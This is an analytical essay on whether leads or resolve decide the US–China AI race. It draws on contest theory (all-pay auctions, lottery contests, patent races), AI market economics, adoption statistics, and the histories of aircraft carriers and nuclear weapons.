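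The hardest change was to the carrier's role. Most admirals had expected aircraft to scout for the battleships, which would do the main fighting. In 1941 Japan combined six carriers into a single force and used it to attack Pearl Harbor. Within a year, carriers had become the most important ships in the Pacific.

The United States has led in aircraft carriers since the Second World War. A country that wants to match it needs carriers, aircraft, escorts, supply ships and thousands of people trained to work on a crowded deck. China's first carrier, which it bought unfinished from the Soviet fleet's remains and completed itself, entered service only in 2012. But countries that couldn't copy American carriers threatened them with submarines and anti-ship missiles instead, so the lead never gave the United States control of its rivals.

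The carrier case is evidence against the idea that the inventor wins, since Britain invented the carrier and fell behind. It also suggests that a lead can last, because the country that learned to use carriers well has kept its lead for about 80 years. But cost is less of a barrier to followers with AI than it was with carriers. Training a frontier model is expensive, but using an existing one is cheap, and an army can download an open-weight model for free. More therefore depends on how well followers reorganise.

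### Five races

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre divide the competition between the United States and China into five races. The first four are to develop the best models, to use AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to use it throughout the economy, and to supply the rest of the world with AI technology. The fifth is a "race to the bottom", in which both sides neglect safety. They think the United States narrowly leads in models but is in a far more precarious position in the other four races.

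It is hard to say which country uses AI more, because surveys ask different questions. In August 2025 about 10 per cent of American businesses told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. When the bureau later asked about AI in any business function, about 18 per cent said they had used it. Individuals use AI much more than these figures suggest. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported that 55 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in August 2025.

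China's official internet agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population. This share is much lower than the American figure partly because it includes everyone, even small children and the very old. China has roughly 900 million people aged 18 to 64, so if all the users were in that group, the share would be about 57 per cent. Some users are younger or older, so the true share is lower, but the gap with the United States may still be small. These surveys also count someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as an engineer who has agents working all day, so they are weak evidence of which economy gains more.

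China is ahead in industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new ones in China in 2024, more than half of the world total, and about 34,000 in the United States. Kahl and Mitre also mention China's "dark factories", which run around the clock without human workers. But most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and don't need a frontier model. The figures show that Chinese companies are good at automating factories. That skill will matter more for AI if better models let robots do less predictable work, because China already has many of the engineers and suppliers who would install the robots.

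In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Kahl predicts that the United States and China may end up leading in different areas. American companies would provide the most advanced AI services, while Chinese companies would spread cheaper models around the world and put AI into machines and factories. He thinks the difference between the best American and Chinese models is already marginal for many everyday uses, such as translation or customer service. This seems less favourable to the United States than Ding's judgement, but Ding emphasises software engineers and businesses' use of software, where the United States is strong, while Kahl gives more weight to manufacturing.

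Both kinds of adoption need compute. Kahl estimates that American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. Companies use compute to answer customers' requests as well as to train models, so a shortage of chips could slow the spread of AI through China's economy even if its businesses were eager to use it.

Military gains are even harder to compare. Kahl and Mitre say that American security agencies don't get early access to the latest models, buy technology slowly and resist changing how they work. They think China has an advantage because its government requires civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces. American access has improved in at least one way. According to Chatham House, the GenAI.mil platform now offers commercial models to the Pentagon's 3 million staff. But Anthropic's dispute with the government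 put the company's part in the platform in doubt.

By Horowitz's standard, giving everyone a chatbot is easy. Replacing some crewed aircraft with large numbers of cheap drones is harder, because an army would have to retrain people, change who gets promoted and let junior officers try things that might fail. A government can order companies to hand over their technology, as China's does, but that doesn't make commanders good at using it. The British government also ordered its naval pilots into the Royal Air Force, and carrier aviation suffered.

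### Do AI markets favour one winner?

A builder with no competitors could take most of the gains from AI, even if using AI matters more than building it. Suppose an AI system saves a German manufacturer €1 million a year and costs €100,000 to run. A monopolist could charge almost €1 million. If several companies offered equally good systems, the price would fall towards €100,000, and the manufacturer would keep most of the savings. So competition between builders partly determines how the gains are split between countries that build AI and countries that use it.

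Economies of scale favour large AI companies. To recover the $2 billion cost of developing a model, a company with 20 million subscribers would need $100 from each, while one with 100 million would need only $20. This keeps small companies out, but it doesn't protect the leader for long, because the leader soon has to pay for another model. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that a new model can usually command a high price for only a few months before better or free ones undercut it. Each customer's requests also use computing power, whereas another copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing. OpenAI's video app Sora was popular at first but failed because it cost more to run than it could earn.

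Network effects are weaker in AI than in many other digital markets. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, which helps explain why one company can dominate. But a chatbot doesn't give better answers just because the user's friends have it too. Having many users does help indirectly, because programmers prefer to write add-ons for popular systems, but they can often make the same add-on work with several models.

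The difficulty of switching products could matter more. A company that has built its procedures around one AI product may stay with it even when a better one appears. But CNAS points out that the company could come to depend on either the model or the application built on it. If a law firm depends on a legal application that can easily change models, the application's maker has the bargaining power, and the model companies have to compete for its business.

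AI companies can also learn from their users. When a programmer rejects a piece of code, the company may be able to use that to train its next model. The most popular product could then improve fastest and become even more popular. So far this has not been enough to keep any company safely ahead. OpenAI released the first hugely popular chatbot in 2022, yet CNAS now lists Anthropic and Google alongside it as the leading developers. Rivals can also copy some of what a model has learned from its users by training their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation.

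The companies that make chips have earned the most so far. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia had revenue of $130 billion and kept 56 per cent of it as net profit, which CNAS says is about five times the average for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. But other designers had about a third of the AI chip market by the end of 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together have about two-thirds of the wider cloud-computing market. The model companies' revenue was growing fast, but their spending on research and compute was even higher than their revenue. In documents for investors, Anthropic predicted that it would become profitable in 2028, and OpenAI predicted that it would in 2030.

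CNAS thinks the most likely result is a few large AI companies with none securely in the lead, though it does not try to predict who will eventually earn the profits. This result falls between two extremes. In one, a company's models could begin to improve themselves and leave the others behind, giving it the whole market. In the other, followers might copy new models so quickly and cheaply that the leaders could no longer earn back their development costs. The leaders might then stop investing, which would slow progress.

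The best models might serve only a small part of the market. A company that only needs to sort its invoices, for example, has little reason to pay for the most capable model. CNAS describes "good enough" models that offer about 80 per cent of the performance for 10 per cent of the price. It cites an estimate that open-weight models already have about 30 per cent of the market and cost about 90 per cent less to use than closed ones.

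The United States could still do very well even if no single company wins. If Nvidia, the cloud companies and the leading AI developers are all American, the country will collect a large share of the world's spending on AI whichever of them is ahead. But much of the benefit will go to businesses around the world that use AI. CNAS thinks China is arguably more competitive in applications than in models, partly because many companies have built applications on free Chinese models. According to Kahl and Mitre, David Sacks has said the United States would be winning if 80 per cent of the world used American AI technology, and losing if 80 per cent used Chinese technology. By that measure, a cheap, widely used model could be worth more than the best one.

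### What if AI can do the work of adoption?

People who expect AGI have a good reply to Ding. Earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to learn to use them, but AGI could do much of the learning itself. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems that a company could employ much like remote workers. Such a system could read the company's manuals, rewrite its old software and train its staff. Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might be a special case because its ability to copy itself could drive its spread.

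To estimate how much difference this could make, RAND economists simulated the years 2025 to 2045 with two kinds of AI: specialised tools that make people more productive, and agents that can act independently and replicate themselves. They found that embracing agents could raise annual economic growth by 3.8 percentage points. If that lasted all 20 years, the economy would end up about twice as large as it would otherwise have been, though RAND does not present its scenarios as predictions.

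Some of the delays would remain. An AI system can draw up a plan for a new factory in an afternoon, but someone still has to build the factory. Hospitals and banks have to decide who is responsible when AI makes a mistake, and regulators have to agree. Voters can also slow adoption. In a poll that CNAS cites, 57 per cent of Americans thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and 70 per cent expected it to reduce the number of jobs.

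Self-adopting AI also wouldn't necessarily favour the country that invented it, because, as Forethought warned, American companies would want to sell it abroad. Even a ban on foreign sales would keep the gains at home only until a rival developed something similar. After that, the number of AI workers in each country would depend mostly on how many chips it had. On Kahl's figures, American companies could run seven times as many copies as Chinese companies if both had equally good models and chips were the only limit. This large advantage would come from having more compute rather than from reaching AGI first.

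Being first matters more for some kinds of power than for others. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that AGI would not automatically give the country that built it geopolitical dominance, because the country would still have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost. It names five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and political upheaval.

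Economic growth probably depends least on being first, unless growth speeds up so much that a small early advantage keeps increasing. A country that got AGI a few months late would lose a few months of extra growth but could still overtake the leader by using AGI better. Influence over information depends on reaching people before they get used to a rival's products, but a country can do this with a cheap model that isn't the best. Kahl and Mitre worry that China is already doing so in developing countries that American companies neglect.

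Being first could matter most for military power, especially in hacking. A model that finds thousands of unknown software flaws is most useful to an attacker before the other side has a similar model and can fix the same flaws. A lead of a few months might be enough to exploit them. New weapons would take longer to build and, as with aircraft carriers, to learn to use.

Being first could be a disadvantage if AI is hard to control, since the first country to build AGI would have the least experience to draw on. Its mistakes might harm everyone, but a follower that survived them could avoid repeating them. Political upheaval, for example from mass unemployment, would probably come first to the country that used AI most, whether or not it had built the best models. Kahl and Mitre think this is a greater danger for the United States than for China, where the government sees automation as a way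 to cope with an ageing workforce.

CNAS warns that AGI might arrive gradually and be hard to observe, so nobody may know who is first. It also advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. That advice would make little sense if coming second meant losing everything.

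## Why might the more determined side beat the side that is ahead?

The leader's head start is fixed when a challenger begins to compete in earnest, but the challenger can keep increasing its effort. Its government can put more money, electricity and engineers into AI and order companies to pool their resources. If it believes that losing the race would mean losing its independence, it may keep adding effort after a comfortable leader has stopped. On this reasoning, the side with more to lose can make up a head start if it begins before the lead has grown too large.

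The premise about survival comes from the Lowy Institute article, which describes a "suicide region" where states fear defeat more than catastrophe. But both sides are in that region, and the argument works only if one side cares more than the other. Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins suggests that some people in the leading country also think everything is at stake.

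### What if China tried harder?

Aschenbrenner comes close to this argument in Situational Awareness (2024). He wrote that if the Chinese leadership "wakes up to AGI", the United States should expect it to make extraordinary efforts to compete. He compared China to Google at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT came out and OpenAI seemed far ahead. Google had not yet concentrated on AI, but it was a serious competitor a year and a half after it started to.

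He expected China to catch up by building more than the United States and stealing its algorithms. He thought electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. A trillion-dollar cluster might need 100 gigawatts, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. China's less advanced chips, he expected, would make training more expensive but not impossible.

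Aschenbrenner allowed that China might not win, because its government might be incompetent or might stifle AI as a threat to the Communist Party. He also thought that American algorithms might soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, if the laboratories could keep them secret. He concluded that the United States should be as determined as China.

The comparison with Google is weaker than it looks because Google already had its own AI chips, a large research staff and more money than OpenAI. Its recovery shows what a stronger competitor can do once it tries. China has the electricity, but by Segal's figures it had only a fifth of America's compute in May 2025.

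Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that Xi Jinping could get around that shortage by putting all of China's chips in one place, if he became convinced that larger models were the key to AI. Chinese companies were then getting more than a million Nvidia chips a year, but the company with the best Chinese models seemed to have only 10,000 to 16,000 of them. American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Dylan Patel thought China could build a gigawatt data centre near the Three Gorges Dam in about six months.

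China could make up for a large difference in total compute by pooling its own, because the American total is divided among rival companies. If five American companies had equal shares of the 75 per cent that Segal attributes to the United States, each would have 15 per cent of the world's compute, the same as all of China. A single Chinese project using all of China's compute could then do a training run as large as any American company's.

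Patel warned, though, that this would let fewer groups try their own ideas, so research would use its compute less efficiently. The government might even crush a company like DeepSeek, which had done well without obvious state support. The other guest, Jon Y, who makes videos about the chip industry, added that a bureaucrat in charge of everything would be a single point of failure. So a determined government can easily order more effort, but it may also make that effort less productive.

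A country's resources also limit how much resolve can increase its effort. A country that already commits 80 per cent of its AI chips to the race can increase its effort by only a quarter until it gets more chips, while one that commits 10 per cent could increase its effort tenfold. So resolve matters most for a side that has large resources and has committed few of them.

A country's lead over a rival that wasn't trying may be a poor guide to what would happen if the rival made a full effort. Gwern remarks that "it is easy to win a race when only one side is racing", though his main point was that the winner would still need a plan.

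### A contest in which both sides pay

Economists have a simple model, the all-pay auction, for a competition between resolve and a head start. Each side chooses how much effort to put in, the side with the higher total wins the whole prize, and neither side gets its effort back. Arye Hillman and John Riley, and later Michael Baye, Dan Kovenock and Casper de Vries, worked out how rational competitors would behave in it. Konrad (2002), in *Investment in the Absence of Property Rights*, solved a version in which one side has a head start and both value the prize equally. Vu and Loiseau (2021), in *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism*, extended the solution to sides that value the prize differently. The numbers in the following example come from their formulas.

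Suppose winning is worth 10 units of effort to the challenger and 6 to the leader. The leader has a head start of 3, so the challenger must spend 3 to catch up. The leader will never spend more than 6, since it would then be worse off even if it won. The challenger could therefore guarantee a win by spending slightly more than 9, which is still less than the 10 that winning is worth to it.

But if the leader expected the challenger to spend 9, it would spend nothing, and the challenger could win with slightly more than 3. If the challenger planned to spend only that, the leader would compete again. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its plan, both must be unpredictable.

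How much each side values the prize determines how unpredictable the other side's effort is. An extra unit of effort costs the leader 1, and the prize is worth 6 to it, so the leader is willing to vary its effort only if each extra unit raises its chance of winning by a sixth. This happens if the challenger's effort is equally likely to fall anywhere between 3 and 9. The prize is worth 10 to the challenger, so each extra unit must raise its chance by a tenth. The leader therefore makes an effort 60 per cent of the time, at a level equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 6, and makes no effort the other 40 per cent.

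The leader makes no effort 40 per cent of the time, and the challenger then wins. In the other 60 per cent of cases, the two sides are evenly matched once the challenger has put in 3 units of effort to cancel the head start, so each wins half of those cases. The challenger's overall chance of winning is therefore 40 per cent plus half of 60 per cent, or 70 per cent.

The result is the same for any head start up to 4, the difference between the two values. Beyond that, the challenger would have to spend more than 10 to be sure of winning, so it sometimes gives up. If the head start is 5, the challenger gives up one time in six. When it competes, it wins 75 per cent of the time, because half the time the leader adds nothing to its head start and loses, and the other half the two are evenly matched. The challenger's overall chance of winning is therefore five-sixths of 75 per cent, or 62.5 per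 cent. For any head start h between 4 and 10, its chance is (100 − h²)/120.

| Head start | Challenger's chance of winning | Challenger's average effort | Leader's average effort | Challenger's chance if winning is worth 10 to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 3 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 6 | 1.8 | 45.5% |
| 4 | 70% | 7 | 1.8 | 42% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 6.25 | 1.25 | 37.5% |
| 8 | 30% | 3 | 0.2 | 18% |
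| 10 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The table partly supports the resolve argument. A more determined challenger can cancel a modest head start completely, but it has to make up the whole gap through its own spending. With a head start of 4, it spends 7 on average for a 70 per cent chance at a prize worth 10, so it gains nothing on average by competing.

*All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2009), which names research races as one application, gives a general formula for each side's expected gain. It depends on a side's reach, the highest total it could achieve without spending more than the prize is worth to it. Resolve and a head start both increase a side's reach. In the example, the challenger's reach is 10 and the leader's is 6 plus its head start. In a two-sided contest, only the side with the greater reach can gain anything on average, but it isn't always more likely to win. With a head start of 5, the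 leader's reach is 11, yet the challenger wins 62.5 per cent of the time, though on average it spends as much as it wins.

Effort is also a poor guide to who will win. Siegel (2011), in *Head Starts in Contests*, found that competitors win more often when they value the prize more or have a head start, but they spend more in the first case and less in the second. In the table, a leader with a head start of 8 wins 70 per cent of the time even though the challenger spends 15 times as much on average. So if China began spending more on AI than the United States, that could mean it was about to overtake, or only that it was behind.

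### What if both sides think everything is at stake?

In the last column of the table, the leader cares as much as the challenger. The challenger is then never the favourite, and its chance of winning against a head start of 5 is 37.5 per cent instead of 62.5 per cent.

Raising the stakes for both sides still helps the challenger. If winning is worth 100 to each and the head start remains 5, the challenger wins 49.9 per cent of the time, because the head start is tiny compared with what both are willing to spend. But its chance never rises above half. This is a problem for anyone who says both that the race is winner-take-all and that the more determined side will win. If losing would be a catastrophe for either country, both have similar reasons to be determined, and equal determination can at most cancel the leader's advantage.

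The two countries could still have different beliefs. Perhaps only one expects superintelligence, or the leader doesn't believe anyone can catch up. Such a difference may not last long, because a challenger's enormous effort is likely to alarm the leader.

The challenger's stake also depends partly on the leader. Konrad considers a ruler who can make his country richer, but a richer country attracts rivals. In some cases the ruler does best to keep his investment just low enough that nobody finds his position worth fighting for. A leader in AI could do something similar by reducing what a rival would lose by coming second. If the leader has a head start of 5 and winning is worth 10 more than losing to the challenger, the challenger competes five times out of six. If the leader shared enough of the benefits to reduce that difference to 5, the challenger would not compete at all. As with Aschenbrenner's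 proposed offer to China, the challenger would have to believe that the sharing would continue.

The contest also changes if there is more than one prize. Siegel (2011) analyses three competitors with different head starts and two equal prizes. If the leader is far enough ahead, the other two sometimes compete only with each other for the prize the leader doesn't take, in what he calls a "minor league". A follower can then win a prize without enough resolve to beat the leader. The market for AI models looks more like this than like a contest for a single prize, at least for now.

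### Resources can outweigh resolve

So far a unit of effort has counted the same for both sides, but Vu and Loiseau's model also allows it to count for more on one side, much as a researcher with plenty of chips may achieve more in an hour than one without. If the leader's effort is twice as effective and there is no head start, a challenger who values winning at 10 against the leader's 6 wins only 42 per cent of the time. If the leader's effort is five times as effective, the challenger wins 17 per cent of the time, and would have to value winning five times as much as the leader to have an even chance.

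AI research also depends on people, data and copied ideas, so a fivefold advantage in compute doesn't make American effort five times as effective. But the example shows how much more determined the side that is behind might have to be to make up for a large gap in productivity.

A challenger can invest in advance to become more productive. *Contests with Investment* (Münster, 2006) studies contests in which both sides can first invest in lowering the cost of their later effort. Halving the cost of effort has the same effect on a side's chance of winning as doubling the value it places on the prize. A country that builds power stations and chip factories for ten years may therefore compete as hard as a much more determined country that didn't prepare. An observer who judged only by the final effort could easily overestimate how determined the prepared country was.

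A company can sometimes overtake a rival by working its existing equipment harder. Jon Y recounts that when Samsung won much of Apple's chip business from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, organised a night shift of researchers so that development never stopped. After a year or two, TSMC had overtaken Samsung. But TSMC already had the factory and the engineers, and a night shift would not help a company without them.

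### When luck decides

In an all-pay auction, the higher total always wins, even if it is only slightly higher. AI research is less predictable, because a well-funded team may spend a year on an idea that fails while a smaller team finds something better.

The Tullock contest allows for luck. Konrad (2007), in *Strategy in Contests*, calls its simplest form the lottery contest. Effort works like buying lottery tickets, so a side that puts in 60 per cent of the total effort has a 60 per cent chance of winning.

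Without a head start, each side's effort in the lottery contest is proportional to the value it places on winning. The challenger in the example therefore wins 10 times out of 16, or 62.5 per cent, compared with 70 per cent in the all-pay auction. The challenger's advantage shrinks further if the result depends even less on effort. For example, if the odds depend on the square root of effort, so that four times as much effort only doubles them, the challenger's chance falls to 56 per cent.

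A head start hurts the challenger more here than in the all-pay auction. Suppose the leader begins with h tickets already in the draw. If h is larger than about 1.4, the leader gains nothing by buying more. The challenger then chooses the effort x that maximises 10x/(x + h) − x, which gives x = √(10h) − h and a chance of winning of 1 − √(h/10). With a head start of 3, the challenger wins 45 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent in the all-pay auction. With head starts of 5 and 8, it wins 29 and 11 per cent of the time.

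The results differ because a determined challenger in an all-pay auction can guarantee a win by spending more than the leader would be willing to, whereas in a lottery it can never be certain of winning, and each extra ticket improves its odds by less than the one before. Luck therefore weakens the argument that determination will overcome a head start. The leader is still at risk, though, because a challenger with a 29 per cent chance will win fairly often.

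### Why a laggard may give up

In both kinds of contest, each side chooses its effort once, without seeing the other's choice. In a real race, the leader can watch the challenger and respond. If one side in the all-pay example had to commit first while the other watched, the side with the greater reach would always win. If the leader had a head start of 3, the challenger could spend 9 and the leader would give up, but if the head start were 5, the challenger would need to spend 11, so it would never try.

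Economists studied this problem in the 1980s by imagining two companies racing for a patent. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) showed that even a tiny lead could end the competition. If the leader can see the follower speeding up and speed up too before it is passed, the follower will never get ahead. Knowing this, the follower drops out to save its money, and the leader can then slow down to the pace it prefers.

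Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached a similar conclusion in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), where two companies take turns moving towards a finish line. Once one has a large enough advantage, the other gives up, and the leader carries on as if it had no rival. The advantage can come from being closer to the finish or from valuing the prize more. Their 1987 paper *Racing with Uncertainty* added luck, which gave the follower some reason to continue, but the leader tried harder than the follower, and both tried hardest when they were close together. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the resolve argument, since the follower tries less hard as it falls behind.

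Konrad and Kovenock study contests in which a series of battles decides who takes the whole prize. Suppose two equally determined sides fight a best-of-three, each battle is an all-pay auction, and the leader has won the first. If the follower won the second, it would have an even chance of winning the third, but it would spend, on average, half the prize's value on that battle. Drawing level would therefore gain it nothing, so it makes no effort in the second battle and loses.

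If the follower values winning at 10 and the leader at 6, the follower can expect to gain 4 from the final battle, so drawing level is worth 4 to it. Winning the second battle is worth the whole 6 to the leader. The follower wins the second battle a third of the time and the final one 70 per cent of the time, so its overall chance is 23 per cent. Without its extra resolve it would have no chance, but the early defeat still hurts it far more than a head start of 3 or 4 for the leader would in a single battle. Overcoming the early loss takes much more resolve. A follower that valued winning at 20 would have a 67 per cent chance.

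Fudenberg and his co-authors also explained when a follower should stay in the race. Even a company that is behind has a reason to compete hard if it might speed up without the leader noticing in time, or make a discovery that puts it ahead in a single jump.

In AI, a follower may be able to hide its effort or advance in a sudden jump. Dylan Patel doubted that outsiders would notice if China replaced a five-gigawatt aluminium plant with a data centre, because China builds so many factories. Progress also sometimes comes in jumps, as with OpenAI's o1, although in that case the jump came from the leader. To overtake, a follower needs secrecy or a different approach as well as effort, because the leader can respond to a rival that openly does the same work.

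In a patent race, the second company to invent a drug may be unable to sell it, whereas the second company to build a good AI model can still sell and use it. So a country that is behind in AI may continue because the work pays for itself. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Lisa Abraham and two colleagues at RAND model a race with such returns along the way. If those returns are large, a follower doesn't have to expect to win, or be unusually determined, to stay in the race.

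### Taking risks to catch up

In all these models, a side that wants to go faster must use its own resources. A country developing AI can also go faster by taking less care, and others may then suffer some of the harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that neglect safety in order to win. It finds that teams could take more risks if they knew how far along their rivals were.

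*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to two countries that can each race to superintelligence or pause. A country that races is faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its AI. A country that wins safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the "winner's advantage". If W is 1, the race is winner-take-all, and if W is 0, it makes no difference who wins. If the winner loses control, both countries lose C, which can be greater than 1.

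Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both countries did the same thing. Under the paper's formulas, with little technological uncertainty, a laggard that raced while the leader paused would raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Recklessness helps the laggard a lot, even without extra resources, but the leader is still more likely to win.

In the winner-take-all case (W = 1), the laggard will race against a pausing leader unless losing control would be at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good (a ratio called C). If W is 0.7, the threshold falls to 2.2, so the laggard is easier to persuade to pause. When W is 1, the leader prefers to pause even against a racing laggard once C exceeds about 1.4, because it is likely to win anyway. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader therefore pauses and the laggard races, which the paper calls "Subversion".

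Two evenly matched countries are in more danger. If W is 1 and C is below about 1.6, both race. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races otherwise.

Some of this depends on the convenient assumption that a country that pauses can still win, and that a later victory is worth as much as an earlier one. In the model, the leader gives up little by pausing, because it keeps an 88 per cent chance of winning if the laggard pauses too. A real moratorium might last for decades or end after the laggard had caught up, which a leader would find harder to accept. The paper is also an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

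The model also gives both countries the same W and the same C, so neither wants to win more than the other. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs about C to future work, but such differences could matter as much as resolve. A country that doesn't believe AI could escape control will race when a more worried country would pause. It will look more determined from outside, even though it is racing because it has overlooked the danger rather than because it values victory more.

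### Determination in wars and nuclear crises

People who think determination beats strength often have wars in mind. Andrew Mack argued in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) that the United States lost in Vietnam partly because it had less at stake. North Vietnam could not invade America, so the Americans fought a limited war, while the Vietnamese communists fought for survival. The communists could win without destroying the American army if they kept fighting until the American public and its politicians no longer thought the war was worthwhile.

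In a nuclear crisis, each side may accept a growing risk of war in the hope that the other will back down first, so the more determined side might be expected to win, though the evidence for this is unclear. Matthew Kroenig found in 2013 that the side with the larger nuclear arsenal was more likely to get its way, and he suggested that nuclear superiority itself made a state more willing to take risks. In the same year, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that having nuclear weapons did not make states better at forcing others to give something up. It is also hard to separate resolve from strength in a case like the Cuban missile crisis, because the United States had more nuclear weapons, stronger forces nearby and arguably more at stake.

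Even if resolve does decide wars and crises, those are contests that one side wins by coercing the other into stopping. A research team has to find the answer to a technical problem, and its willingness to endure hardship may allow more attempts but doesn't make any of them succeed. North Vietnam's determination helped it outlast the United States, but didn't enable it to build a better air force.

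Resolve in this sense could still matter in AI if one country tried to stop the other. The threats of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe work best if the country making them seems willing to risk a war. That country wouldn't need the better AI model, only a way to attack its rival's data centres.

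## What does the history of nuclear weapons show about leads and resolve?

Models of contests suggest that a determined challenger can cancel a modest head start, but they don't show how often this happens. The history of nuclear weapons provides some real cases. The goal was clear, one country had a monopoly for four years, and more than a dozen others tried to get the same weapon.

### Germany drops out

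German chemists discovered nuclear fission in the winter of 1938–39, so other countries had good reason to fear that Germany was ahead. According to the historian Mark Walker, the German and American projects achieved similar results until the summer of 1942. The United States then began building factories to make a bomb, and Germany did not.

In late 1941, after the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled, the German army's weapons office concluded that nuclear research could not affect the outcome of the war and handed the project to a civilian agency. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, met the physicists. Werner Heisenberg, who led them, was sceptical about a bomb, and Germany gave up the idea, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Walker adds that Speer kept supporting the research, and that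 Heisenberg had argued for continuing it because the Americans were probably doing the same work. But the research never grew into an industrial programme, and by 1945 the Germans had not even got a reactor running.

A lack of resolve probably doesn't explain why Germany stayed out of the race for an atomic bomb. The German government desperately wanted to win the war, but a bomb that arrived after the war would have been useless, and the factories to build it would have taken workers and materials away from weapons that could be ready sooner. A country can stay out of a particular race because it is determined to win a larger contest.

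The United States could afford to enter the nuclear race. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found that the American bomb project was little more than theory in late 1942 but had 125,310 workers at its peak in June 1944. He estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on it before the end of the war. Most of them didn't know what they were making, and many did not stay long. At Hanford, where reactors made plutonium, an average of 20 per cent of the construction workers left every month. Because the government could keep hiring, its determination didn't depend on that of its workers.

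The Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Wellerstein (2013) calculates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 per cent of this went on the plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, and only 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. He thinks Germany's failure to reach the industrial stage matters much more than any mistakes Heisenberg made about the physics.

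The Manhattan Project took less than 1 per cent of American spending on the war. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending on tanks at about three times as much. American resources were so large that a tiny share was enough. Germany would have had to commit a much larger share of a smaller economy while under bombardment.

### Racing after the rival has stopped

American scientists pushed for the project mainly because they feared a German bomb. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the plutonium laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones were due. He had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans did. He was right, but that same month the Germans were deciding not to act on what they knew. According to the review *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic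 Bomb*, the central argument of Walker's 2024 book is that the German project was important because of how others perceived it, not because of what it achieved.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb project was not making progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, was not satisfied, because a lack of evidence for a German bomb project didn't prove that there wasn't one. In late November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, concluded from captured documents and laboratories that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, then left Los Alamos because his reason for being there no longer applied, but none of the other scientists followed him.

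The spending shows how little the project depended on its original purpose. Judging by the official history's monthly figures, which a reader quotes in a comment on Wellerstein's article about the workforce, the project had spent about $1.7 billion by the end of July 1945. It spent almost four-fifths of this after the British reached their conclusion, and more than a quarter after Goudsmit reached his.

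By then the project had other purposes. The United States was still at war with Japan, and a government that had nearly finished such an expensive weapon was unlikely to abandon it. In 1942 uncertainty about Germany had been a good reason to hurry, because a German monopoly would have been a disaster. But the project that began out of fear of losing a race continued after reassuring news about Germany. Without that fear, the United States might have waited until after the war, when a programme this large would have been much harder to justify, and nuclear weapons might have arrived several years later than they did.

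### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet Union had a small nuclear project during the war, and its spies kept it informed about the American one. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin put a committee under Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police, in charge of building a bomb. In January 1946 Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific leader, to work on a grand scale and promised him whatever help he needed. These decisions are good evidence of resolve because Stalin made them well before anyone knew whether the project would succeed. The country had just lost about 27 million people, and its economy was roughly a quarter the size of America's.

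Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb, a share of the population similar to that of the American project. He suspects fewer of them were free to quit than their American counterparts. Many were prisoners, and Beria's officials used them to dig mines and build the secret cities where the reactors stood.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Stalin's order. The American army had taken just under three years from setting up the Manhattan Project to its first test. So the Soviet Union took a year longer, although it already knew that a bomb would work and had a detailed description of one.

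The description came mostly from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies, which would mean the spies saved it two or three years. In 1951 it tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design, so its physicists probably didn't need the American design for much longer than that.

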